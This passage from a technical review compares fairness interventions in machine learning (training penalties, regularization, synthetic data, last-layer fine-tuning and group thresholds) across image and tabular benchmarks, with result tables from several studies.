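where I, the mutual information, measures how strongly the trained model depends on the particular people in its training data. The labels do not appear in the formula, but the group sizes do. With 1,000 people and the same value of I, the limit is 2.7 times as high when the groups have 900 and 100 members as when each has 500. A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) has similar requirements. For a parity gap measured in training to be reliable, the model's dependence on its training data has to grow more slowly than the dataset, and no group's share of the population can approach zero.

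### Chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova and colleagues tested several training-time methods on networks that detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They used 223,413 images, setting aside a fifth for validation, and a separate test set. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

| Method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
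| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

The ordinary network already performed almost equally well for both sexes on its training images, so the penalties had little difference to reduce. On the test images, two of the three penalties appear to have made the gap between the sexes much wider.

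However, the test set had only 234 images, so differences of a few hundredths in AUC between men and women could easily arise by chance. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the gap stayed between 0.005 and 0.011 with every method. It is therefore unclear whether the penalties harmed fairness, but there is good evidence that they did little to improve it. They did reduce accuracy on the validation images, where the equalized-odds penalty lowered the average AUC by about 0.01 for both sexes and the demographic parity penalty lowered it by 0.02.

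The equal-loss penalty did better, raising the validation AUC by nearly 0.02 for both sexes while the training AUC fell from about 0.95 to 0.91. This suggests that the penalty worked partly as ordinary regularization, by keeping the network from fitting its training images so closely. For one condition, consolidation, the penalty cut the test gap between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016 but widened the differences between age groups.

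A face recognition network was less accurate for women than for men, so Cherepanova and colleagues changed the training loss to require a wider separation between different women's faces. In validation, on new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap between the sexes fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. But on people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

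### MinDiff in small and large networks

If penalties fail because the network has fitted its training data, the same penalty should work better in a smaller network. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues tested this in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) using MinDiff, the main training-time method in TensorFlow's fairness toolkit. MinDiff penalizes the distance between the two groups' score distributions among people whose true label is positive, so it targets equal opportunity.

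They trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in CelebA and measured how much more often the networks missed blond men than blond women. Networks wider than about 11 channels could fit all the training images. The table shows averages over ten runs for the narrowest and widest networks in the comparison, trained with the heaviest penalty they tried.

| Network | Test error | Gap in miss rates |
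|---|---|---|
| Width 5, ordinary training | 4.7% | 48.8 points |
| Width 5, MinDiff | 5.5% | 37.1 points |
| Width 64, ordinary training | 5.0% | 42.5 points |
| Width 64, MinDiff | 5.4% | 41.6 points |

In the narrow network, the MinDiff penalty reduced the miss-rate gap by nearly 12 points and accuracy by 0.7 points. In the wide network, accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the gap hardly changed. In a large network with no training errors, the gap on the training images reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, so MinDiff had no gap left to reduce. The results on Waterbirds showed the same pattern.

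### Making every group worse off

A method that uses no information about errors on new data can still appear to improve fairness. A classifier that guesses at random has the same error rates in every group, so making a network's predictions more random tends to narrow the gap in error rates between groups. Reporting only overall accuracy and the size of this gap would make the effect look like a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

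Zietlow and colleagues looked for this effect on CelebA. They compared ordinary training with oversampling, an adversarial method, fairness penalties, separate classifiers for each group, blended training examples and synthetic images, averaging results over 13 labels such as eyeglasses. Most of these methods improved equal opportunity and equalized odds. Apart from two versions of Zietlow and colleagues' own method, all of them lowered accuracy for both men and women, with the larger loss in the better-served group, and all but one also lowered the true positive rate.

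This is an extreme form of leveling down, in which even the group the method is supposed to help ends up worse off. Zietlow and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including noise that penalties add to the gradients, unsuitable synthetic images, and early stopping, but they did not test these separately. Their results cover one collection of photographs, and they exclude demographic parity from their argument.

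The gap alone does not show any of this, so they recommend reporting worst-group accuracy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to leveling down on moral and legal grounds. In cancer screening, equalizing detection rates by lowering the better one means missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other. They argue that this harms patients for no one's benefit, shows a lack of concern for them, and does nothing about the original disadvantage. Their objection is to losses that aren't needed for anyone else to gain, so it doesn't apply when a bank has a fixed number of loans and must refuse some people from one group to accept more from another.

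Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rates that every group must reach. In the lending example, the true positive rates were 90% for group 1 and 60% for group 2. A minimum of 80% would require the bank to accept four more creditworthy applicants from group 2 and require no change for group 1. The bank would probably make some more bad loans in group 2, so accuracy could still fall, but refusing creditworthy people in group 1 would not help it meet the target.

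### Synthetic images for the worst group

If the remaining gap comes from poor generalization, more training data for the worst group should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated such data with a GAN, a network that can turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. Their method works as follows:

1. After each training step, find the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data.
2. Take a photograph from that group and find others with the same label whose lists of numbers are similar.
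3. Blend several of these lists at random and generate a new image from the result, with the same label.
4. Add the image to an extended training set, from which the network draws some of its later batches.

They applied the method to 32 labels in CelebA, treating each combination of sex and label as a group.

| | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
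| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Synthetic images for all groups | 87.3% | 61.8% | 21.9 points |
| Synthetic images for the worst group | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

The targeted images raised worst-group accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Generating images for all groups had almost no effect. This result doesn't fit the variance explanation well, since extra variety alone should have helped. Much of the benefit probably came from training the network on a different mix of groups, which involves the usual trade-off between accuracy on the worst group and accuracy on the others.

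When Zietlow and colleagues defined the groups by sex alone and trained on 10,000 images, they found no such trade-off. Untargeted synthetic images raised both overall and worst-group accuracy by about 0.2 points, although the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points. Simpler techniques were at least as useful. On the 13 labels from their main comparison, the synthetic images raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 89.6%. RandAugment, a standard package of random image distortions, raised it to 90.2% on its own and to 90.3% when combined with the synthetic images.

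### Keeping some training errors

As with example weights, regularization can leave some training errors that a fairness method can reduce. With strong L2 regularization on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst training group was 40.4% with ordinary training and 93.4% with group DRO. Most of that difference remained on test data.

Even a regularized network can generalize worse for small groups. On Waterbirds, the network's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. A group of 100 gets ten times the adjustment of a group of 10,000, so training gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone.

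Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with several forms of regularization. One of them, flooding, replaces the prediction loss L with

|L − b| + b

Whenever the loss falls below a chosen level b, training pushes it back up, so the network never fits its training data completely. After training, group thresholds were also set on validation data to keep the gap in miss rates to at most 10 percentage points. All the methods in the table therefore aim for the same limit on this gap, which makes their error rates easier to compare.

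| Method, followed by group thresholds | Test error, width 5 | Test error, width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| MinDiff | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| MinDiff, weak L2 regularization | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| MinDiff, strong L2 regularization | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| MinDiff, flooding | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Without regularization, adding MinDiff gave slightly worse results than using thresholds alone, at both widths. With early stopping or flooding, the wide network's error rate was 1.1 points lower than with thresholds alone. This is some of the better evidence that training-time methods can preserve accuracy in deep networks, although the best results came from combining them with post-processing.

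Part of the gain could come from the regularization itself, since the table has no regularized network without MinDiff. But when Veldanda and colleagues tripled the weight on MinDiff under early stopping, the error rate fell from 5.5% to 4.7%, so the penalty probably contributed. The 4.7% result came from stopping when the prediction loss on validation data stopped improving. Using the total loss, which includes the fairness penalty, gave 6.8%. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only a little, and early stopping or L2 regularization worked better.

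### Held-out data and the last layer

Another possible remedy is to calculate the fairness penalty on data the network has not fitted. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this with the chest X-rays, and the average test gap was 0.062 with the equal-loss penalty, 0.091 with the equalized-odds penalty and 0.054 with the demographic parity penalty. Ordinary training had a smaller gap, 0.047, though the small test set makes these differences uncertain too. Gradient descent uses the held-out images to adjust millions of parameters, so the network can overfit the penalty on them. Choosing two group thresholds on the same images carries much less risk of overfitting.

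Last-layer fine-tuning adjusts more than two numbers but far fewer than training the whole network does. Mao and colleagues applied it, with and without a fairness penalty, to an ordinary network trained on CelebA. They also tried it on a balanced set of 6,276 images, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women. The table shows averages over 20 runs. The gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

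| Method | Test accuracy (weighted) | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network with penalty | 91.4% | 0.0 points | 49.9 points |
| Last layer, no penalty | 91.3% | 30.8 points | 32.7 points |
| Last layer, balanced data | 90.8% | 10.0 points | 20.7 points |
| Last layer, penalty | 90.1% | 17.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 89.2% | 3.1 points | 10.7 points |

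Applying the penalty to the whole network gave a gap of zero in training and 49.9 points in testing. Retraining the last layer with both balanced data and the penalty removed most of that gap and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. On the UTKFace dataset, where the task was to tell whether someone was over 35, the same combination cut the gap from 14.1 to 2.6 points and lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.1%. The penalty alone did not reduce the gap there.

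Balanced data may help partly by correcting a flaw in the penalty. Mao and colleagues use the same equalized-odds formula as Cherepanova and colleagues, and this formula divides by the size of the whole group. Only 2% of the men in CelebA's training images are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so a network that missed every blond man would add only about 2 points to the men's side of the comparison. When half of each sex is blond, the formula tracks the real error rates.

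The small size of the last layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues found that retraining any other block of the network on the balanced data, except the first layer, also avoided the overfitting. They did not test any of these versions against group thresholds, so the 2.2 points cannot be compared with the loss from post-processing at the same gap.

### Building the constraint into training

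Penalties leave the final gap uncertain, so if the bank wants to specify the gap in advance, it has to train the network under a hard constraint. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) tested algorithms that minimize the average loss while keeping the difference between the groups' losses within a limit. They found no algorithm that has been proven to work for this problem in general, because a neural network's loss has many local minima and sharp corners, and each training step uses only a random sample of the data.

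They predicted income for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with race as the sensitive attribute, and ran each algorithm ten times. The best compromise came from a method that adjusts a multiplier on the constraint during training, much as Agarwal and colleagues do between rounds. On test data, it lowered an index of unequal error rates from 0.155 to 0.108 and raised the error rate from 20.9% to 22.3%. An ordinary penalty lowered the index only to 0.141, with an error rate of 21.1%. Because the two methods reached different levels of disparity, these figures do not show which has the better trade-off curve.

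The constraints were satisfied on the training data but slightly violated on the test data. The network was small and still misclassified around a fifth of its training examples, so the benchmark does not test constrained training where overfitting is worst. The main practical advantage of the constrained algorithms was that they were easier to control. In a second task with five marital-status groups, they were less sensitive to their settings than the penalty method, whose results depended heavily on the penalty's weight.

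Troxell and colleagues' fairness layer enforces its constraint both during training and when the model makes predictions, so the constraint cannot fail after training in the same way. In the image experiments, the constraint limited the difference between the groups' average scores. During training, the layer also removes the part of each gradient that would push the scores toward violating the constraint.

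They tested five image networks on two tasks, detecting smiles in CelebA and telling whether people in the FairFace dataset were over 30. The table gives the accuracy of the best-performing network, a transformer called Swin-T.

| Method | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Layer in training and prediction | 91.8% | 80.8% |
| Same correction, after training only | 88.8% | 76.5% |
| Penalty during training | 50.1% | 55.1% |

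All three methods met the constraint. Across the five networks, including the layer in training raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.3 points over applying the correction afterward. Networks trained with the penalty did no better than chance. The constraint allowed average scores to differ by only 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace. To meet it, Troxell and colleagues had to make the penalty so heavy that the networks largely stopped learning the task.

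These results support joint training, but the post-processing method in the comparison was weak. With two groups, the closest batch of scores that meets the constraint is found by shifting everyone in a group by the same amount. If two equally large groups have average scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the correction subtracts 0.5 from everyone in the first and adds 0.5 to everyone in the second. This is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group, but these thresholds equalize average scores instead of decisions and ignore accuracy. Thresholds chosen for the best accuracy at a given gap in acceptance rates might have done better.

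The advantage was smaller on other data. For small-business loans, the layer's AUC was about 1.5% higher than the later correction's, averaged over 25 random splits. For predicting employees' wages, the two methods had almost the same error.

The layer also needs to know each person's group at prediction time, which training-time methods usually avoid. A person's score can depend on who else is in the batch. If applications arrive a few at a time, the bank can use a version that lets single batches exceed the limit and corrects for this in later ones, so that the average violation approaches the limit over many batches. Enforcing equalized odds at prediction time would also require each applicant's true outcome, which the bank does not yet know.

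## Comparisons on tabular data

Troxell and colleagues' image networks did better with joint training than with a later correction, but that correction did not take accuracy into account. On tabular data, researchers have tested stronger post-processing methods on a much larger scale. An early study supported the view that post-processing loses the most accuracy. The largest study contradicts it, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers compared the methods.

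### Forty public models

Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, collected 40 highly rated models from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code and compete. They took eight models for each of five datasets: German credit records, Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, home loan applications, and passengers on the Titanic. Most of the models were ensembles of decision trees, and none was a neural network. They applied seven fairness methods to each model and ranked the methods by how much bias they removed across seven measures.

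Post-processing removed the most bias in 21 of the 40 models. Biswas and Rajan report that it always lowered accuracy and F1, by averages of 7.5% and 10.1%. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds.) In their figures for individual models, which differ somewhat from this summary, accuracy fell in all 21, by about 13 points on average, but F1 rose in two. Adversarial training removed the most bias in 11 models and lowered accuracy by more than 21 points in four of them. Reweighing removed the most bias in seven and barely changed accuracy. Biswas and Rajan concluded that post-processing often reduces performance substantially and that pre-processing is preferable in most cases.

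Ranking methods by how much bias they remove can place useless models near the top. Reject-option classification lowered the accuracy of one logistic regression on Adult from 84.5% to 26.1%. A model could get roughly that accuracy by predicting a high income for nearly everyone, since about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes. On the German credit data, adversarial training reduced several gaps to exactly zero in five models, but their accuracy and F1 match what a bank would get by approving every applicant.

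The Titanic models account for eight of the 21 cases in which post-processing came first. Their predicted survival rates for men and women originally differed by 64 to 81 percentage points. Post-processing reduced the gap to between 3 and 5 points, and average accuracy fell from about 81% to 65%. Women actually survived far more often than men, so any method that closed the gap would have lost a lot of accuracy.

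The results for reweighing are also doubtful, because the weights were probably used to calculate the measures on the test data while the predictions stayed the same. In all seven models where reweighing came first, the gap in true positive rates and three other measures were the same before and after, to three decimal places. Example weights can change the other measures, such as the acceptance gap, without changing any predictions. A weight shared by everyone with the same group and label cancels out of a group's true positive rate but not its acceptance rate.

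The study provides little evidence about accuracy at equal fairness because it compares methods at very different levels of disparity. The base models also differ, since the training-time methods replace the original Kaggle model with a new one.

### Eleven tasks and twenty combinations

Cruz and Hardt designed their study to avoid both problems. They used five prediction tasks from the 2018 US census survey: income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time, and whether someone had moved house. These datasets have between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. A sixth dataset, from a medical survey, has 49,075. They left out COMPAS because of data collection errors. They also left out the German credit data because it has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and its encoding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately.

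The census tasks first compared four racial groups, then only the two largest. Counting both versions and the medical survey, which had three groups, there were 11 tasks. Each was tested with 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The four learning algorithms were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

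| Fairness method | Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Pre-processing | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Pre-processing | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Training | 4 |
| Grid search | Training | 3 |
| FairGBM | Training | 1 |

Learned fair representations, from Zemel and colleagues, represents each record using a set of prototypes. The correlation remover predicts each feature from the sensitive attribute with a linear formula, then subtracts the prediction. Exponentiated gradient, from Agarwal and colleagues, trains a model in a series of weighted rounds, and grid search is a simpler version that tries a range of fixed penalties. FairGBM trains boosted trees under a fairness constraint.

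Cruz and Hardt trained each combination with 50 random settings, producing 1,000 models per task and 11,000 in total. Trying many settings helped reveal the competing methods' best results, since the same algorithm can produce very different levels of disparity depending on its tuning.

### Unequal disparity and unequal base models

Comparing thresholds set for exact equality with a method that leaves some disparity can make the thresholds look worse than they are. Cruz and Hardt therefore used their linear program to find the best thresholds for each permitted level of disparity, in steps of one point, so that they could compare each competing model with thresholds that left the same disparity.

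Differences between base models are harder to remove. Even when every fairness method uses the same learning algorithm, a method can also change how well the model predicts, for instance by acting as regularization or by using much more computing time. The researcher therefore needs to know how accurate the constrained model would be without its constraint.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt estimate this with a procedure they call unprocessing, which keeps the constrained model's scores and chooses a new threshold for each group to maximize accuracy alone. Suppose a fairness penalty raised every score in group 2 by 0.2 and changed nothing else. Raising group 2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would restore the original decisions, with their original accuracy and disparity.

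In their notation, π_r(f) is the result of choosing the most accurate group thresholds for model f while keeping every difference in true and false positive rates within r. Post-processing uses a small r. Unprocessing removes the limit:

unprocessed f = π_∞(f)

Unprocessing should barely change an ordinary model. If scores are calibrated within each group, a share t of the people who score t will repay. Accepting one of them has an expected cost of c_FP · (1 − t), and refusing one has an expected cost of c_FN · t. The two are equal when

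t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The formula for the best threshold does not include group membership, so the threshold is the same for everyone. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group, and in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, unprocessing barely changed models trained this way.

The paper demonstrates the method on two models from the income task. Model A had the highest accuracy. Model B had the highest average of accuracy and fairness, and was fairer than A but less accurate. The following invented figures show how unprocessing makes such models comparable.

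| | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 30 points |
| B | 82% | 5 points |
| B, unprocessed | 85% | 28 points |
| A, with thresholds for a 5-point gap | 84% | 5 points |

B is 5 points less accurate than A, but only 3 of those points come from its fairness constraint. The other 2 remain after unprocessing, so B's scores are worse than A's. One would therefore expect thresholds on A's scores to be more accurate than B at B's level of disparity, and here they are, by 2 points. If unprocessing had raised B's accuracy to 89%, the bank should have set its thresholds on B's scores instead.

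The real models followed the same order. A was still more accurate than B after Cruz and Hardt unprocessed both, and thresholds on A's scores gave a better trade-off curve than thresholds on B's. In other pairs of models on the income data, the model that was more accurate after unprocessing also had the better curve at every level of disparity. Woodworth and colleagues' one-feature model shows that this does not always hold, but Cruz and Hardt found no exceptions in their data.

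### Thresholds on the most accurate model

For each task, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the one most accurate on validation data without considering fairness, and set group-specific thresholds on its scores. In all 11 tasks, this model's trade-off curve on test data matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals.

When Cruz and Hardt used boosted trees throughout and left out post-processing, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-off curves, and both pre-processing methods had much worse ones. Learned fair representations could reach low disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy. On these tasks, training-time methods preserved more accuracy than pre-processing, as is commonly claimed, but they had no advantage over thresholds.

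Unprocessing also helps explain why. Before unprocessing, the fairness-constrained models for the income task had lower accuracy and smaller gaps than the ordinary models. Afterward, the two sets largely overlapped. The training-time methods had apparently learned scores much like those of ordinary models and mainly shifted the groups' decisions relative to each other, which thresholds can do directly. If they had found features that ordinary training missed, the unprocessed models should have been more accurate than the ordinary ones.

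That may have happened to a small extent. Ordinary boosted trees were the most accurate on income and health insurance. The most accurate model used the correlation remover on commuting time and employment, and grid search on moving house. Cruz and Hardt reason that these fairness methods must have produced better scores, because unprocessing would not otherwise have made them the most accurate. One possible reason is computing time, as exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

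A bank that trained only ordinary models might therefore fall slightly short of the best curve on some tasks. The experiments show that thresholds are enough given the best available scores, but those scores may come from a model trained with a fairness method.

### Limits of the result

The most accurate model in every census task used boosted trees, which often outperform neural networks on tabular data. The study therefore shows that thresholds on the best tree model matched or beat neural networks trained for fairness. It is weaker evidence on whether a bank that must use a neural network should choose thresholds or a fairness penalty.

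The thresholds also used each person's race when making decisions, which the law may not allow. The tests covered only error-rate parity, although theory also favors thresholds for demographic parity if the scores are close to Bayes-optimal.

Some of the 11 tasks had only small gaps to close. The most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points with four racial groups but only 16 with two. In the two-group versions of the employment and moving tasks, the most accurate models had gaps below one point before any correction. Closing such a small gap can hardly reduce accuracy much, and Cruz and Hardt discourage using these versions as fairness benchmarks. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were wide enough to hide a moderate advantage for another method. Cruz and Hardt also suggest that scores may be further from optimal on small datasets, which would make thresholds perform worse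 there.

They did not test images or text. They argue that thresholds succeed because boosted trees on large tables probably come close to Bayes-optimal scores, but a deep network on raw pixels may not.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some newer studies still report that post-processing loses more accuracy than training-time methods. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a new training-time penalty with equalized-odds post-processing on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The equalized-odds gaps were 2.3 points with the penalty and 2.1 with post-processing, so the accuracies can be compared at roughly equal fairness. Accuracy was 83.3% with the penalty and 80.3% with post-processing.

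However, the base models may have differed, since AUC was 90.2% with the penalty and 84.4% with post-processing. Group thresholds don't change the underlying scores, so a difference this large suggests that either the post-processed model had worse scores to begin with or its AUC reflects the adjusted decisions. In the first case, part of the 3-point difference in accuracy would come from the weaker base model rather than the fairness method.

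Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, tested 12 fairness methods on seven health datasets, using six learning algorithms based on logistic regression or decision trees. They checked 11 fairness measures and counted a model as fair on a measure if the two groups differed by less than 0.15. In one example, ensembles of randomized trees predicted Alzheimer's disease with 83.7% accuracy. Optimized Pre-processing improved most of the fairness measures but lowered accuracy to 71.4%. Prejudice Remover, the training-time penalty, gave 82.8%.

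Both of the flaws that Cruz and Hardt identified affect this example, which seems to favor training-time methods strongly. The methods left different amounts of disparity, and Prejudice Remover builds a new model instead of adjusting the original trees. The original model also met all 11 fairness limits on average, so it needed little correction. The unmodified models also met nearly all the limits on a dataset of diabetes patients in US hospitals, and Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that some applications may need no mitigation.

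In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) reached a different conclusion. They trained most of their models on synthetic records made with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output reveals little about any one person. Changing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. They used Adult, COMPAS, Utah census records and a simulated dataset, with three kinds of classifier.

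In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests, reject-option classification and equalized-odds post-processing tended to give the best trade-offs across privacy levels. Both did badly in Biswas and Rajan's tests, but Angelozzi and Arcolezi judged each method by accuracy and fairness together. Reweighing reliably improved fairness but often lowered predictive performance. Exponentiated gradient kept performance close to that of models without a fairness method but reduced disparity less.

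The trade-off curves only partly solve the problem of comparing methods at different levels of disparity, because reweighing has no adjustable setting and gives only one point for each model. Exponentiated gradient could lose less accuracy simply because it corrects less of the disparity. Applying the methods to the same kinds of classifier limits differences between base models. But noisy synthetic records could affect methods at different stages differently, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary data.

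Pre-processing has had fewer careful tests. The main tabular experiments by Sohn and colleagues, for example, compared pre-processing methods only with one another. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* notes that pre-processing has received less attention than training-time and post-processing methods and lacks standard evaluation tools.

### More than two classes and no group at prediction

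Zhang and colleagues tested the case Cruz and Hardt left out, in which the model cannot use anyone's group at prediction time. They applied their training-time and post-processing methods to problems with up to 16 classes. The post-processing method estimates each person's group from the other features and uses that estimate to adjust the predicted probabilities.

The table shows results under demographic parity, averaged over three runs. The income task has five income bands and five racial groups, and the exam task sorts 1.4 million Brazilian students into five score levels. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression for Adult, small neural networks for the other two tabular tasks, and a residual network for CelebA. The CelebA task was to recognize both smiles and big noses, with age as the sensitive attribute.

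| Task | Training-time accuracy | Training-time disparity | Post-processing accuracy | Post-processing disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8% | 0.5 points | 83.2% | 0.5 points |
| Exam scores | 29.6% | 1.9 points | 27.5% | 0.6 points |
| Income bands | 47.0% | 2.6 points | 44.3% | 5.5 points |
| CelebA | 71.5% | 1.6 points | 73.8% | 1.7 points |

On income bands, the training-time method was both more accurate and fairer, which is one of the clearest results in its favor on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt found no such advantage on income data from the same census survey, but their thresholds used each person's actual race. Errors in estimating race may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues prove that errors in estimating the group can make their post-processing method both less accurate and less fair, and five racial groups may be hard to tell apart from census answers. This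 explanation is uncertain because the two studies also differ in their fairness criterion and number of classes.

The two methods had nearly equal results on Adult. On exam scores, the training-time method was more accurate but left three times as much disparity, so we can't rank the two from these figures. Both methods had the same target limit on disparity but ended at different levels, so Cruz and Hardt's first problem is only partly solved. Their second is less of a concern because both methods used the same kind of model on each dataset. Zhang and colleagues drew full trade-off curves only to compare methods within the same stage, and they did not use the table to rank the stages.

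Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods on exam scores and income bands. They trained with the fairness constraint until the disparity fell below a chosen level, such as 10 or 15 points for equalized odds on exam scores, and then applied post-processing. The combination was slightly better in some cases, but its results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. In Veldanda and colleagues' wide image networks, by contrast, combining a regularized training-time penalty with thresholds gave the lowest error. Those networks could fit all their training images, while Zhang and colleagues' small tabular networks probably could not, so the two experiments may have tested different problems.

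In the table, post-processing was 2.3 points more accurate on CelebA at nearly the same disparity. Zhang and colleagues then made the task harder by combining more attributes into classes and groups, with equalized odds as the criterion. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by disparity in points.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training-time method | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4 classes | 75.8%, 14.6 | 75.2%, 5.9 | 75.2%, 5.6 |
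| 4 groups, 8 classes | 63.5%, 43.7 | 58.5%, 9.1 | 60.9%, 8.3 |
| 8 groups, 16 classes | 56.3%, 71.4 | 48.9%, 34.8 | 46.4%, 26.0 |

With two groups, both methods removed more than half the disparity and lowered accuracy by about half a point. With four groups, post-processing was 2.4 points more accurate than the other method and slightly fairer. With eight groups, post-processing was less accurate but left a smaller disparity, and neither method came near the 5-point limit that Zhang and colleagues had set.

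## Comparisons on images and text

Cruz and Hardt's strong result for group thresholds covers only tabular data. A network trained on images or text must learn its own features, so a fairness constraint during training can influence more than it does with census data. Researchers who compared the stages on images disagree about which works best, partly because they chose very different post-processing methods.

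### Thirteen methods on four image tasks

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared four pre-processing, six training-time and three post-processing methods in *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Deep Learning Models*. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and repeated every experiment ten times. The paper is an earlier version of the image study that found post-processing clearly worse than the other two stages.

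In CelebA, the task was to recognize blond hair, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In UTKFace, the task was to recognize gender, with age as the sensitive attribute in one version and race in the other. The last dataset, CIFAR-10S, contains pictures of objects, and its artificial sensitive attribute is whether a picture is in color or grayscale. The table shows the smallest and largest equalized-odds gaps, in percentage points, left by the methods in each stage.

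| Stage | CelebA | UTKFace, age | UTKFace, race | CIFAR-10S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | 4.8 to 43.8 | 25.6 to 75.5 | 2.1 to 6.8 | 1.2 to 13.1 |
| Training-time | 12.7 to 49.5 | 26.5 to 86.3 | 1.6 to 23.4 | 1.0 to 28.2 |
| Post-processing | 52.4 to 57.6 | 73.4 to 81.1 | 15.0 to 17.9 | 8.2 to 25.0 |

Pre-processing did best overall and post-processing worst. On CelebA, undersampling left a gap of 4.8 points and last-layer fine-tuning 12.7, while no post-processing method got below 52.4. But methods in the same stage also differed greatly. Oversampling left a gap of 43.8 points, nine times as large as undersampling's.

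In Yang and colleagues' comparison, pre-processing and training-time methods tended to be both more accurate and fairer than post-processing. Bias Mimicking, which they class as pre-processing, was the most accurate method on almost every task. Last-layer fine-tuning was fast and fair but lost significant accuracy. Two post-processing methods had decent accuracy on faces but fell below 70% on CIFAR-10S.

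It is hard to tell from these results how much accuracy each method loses. The study's table of gaps has no untreated network as a baseline, and it shows each method at its recommended settings instead of along a trade-off curve. Both errors that Cruz and Hardt warn about, comparing methods at different levels of disparity and comparing methods that use different base models, could therefore affect the ranking.

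The differences between pre-processing methods match the pattern seen earlier in high-capacity networks, where weighting and duplicating examples lose their effect but deleting examples still works. On CIFAR-10S, weighting left a gap of 13.1 points after 200 passes through the data, and oversampling left 10.8 points after 100. Undersampling left only 1.5 points, even after 2,000 passes through its smaller dataset.

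### Methods that hide the group

All three post-processing methods left the network unchanged and altered its input images, and none used group thresholds. Two are versions of FairReprogram, which adds the same learned pattern to every image, either as a patch or around the border. The third, Fairness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation, trains a second network to alter each image individually. In each case, an adversary is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's response, and the alteration is trained to make that prediction fail.

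This applies the idea of an adversarial fair representation after training. Yang and colleagues also tested an adversarial method that acts during training. Of the six training-time methods, it had the largest gap on all four tasks and the lowest accuracy on every dataset. On CelebA its gap was 49.5 points, close to the 52.4 of the best post-processing method. Hiding the group worked badly at both stages, so the poor results for post-processing may be due more to hiding the group than to doing so after training.

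Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Altering a photograph to hide race may also remove skin color and other features that the network needs, which harms both accuracy and fairness. By contrast, domain-independent training, which gives each group its own output on top of shared features, had the smallest gap of all 13 methods on two of the four tasks. But its gap on UTKFace with age was 81.0 points.

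These post-processing methods were not always worse than training-time methods. On CIFAR-10S, the method that alters each image individually left a gap of 8.2 points, which was smaller than the gap left by four of the six training-time methods. On CelebA, however, the same method's accuracy and balanced accuracy differed considerably, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small number of blond people.

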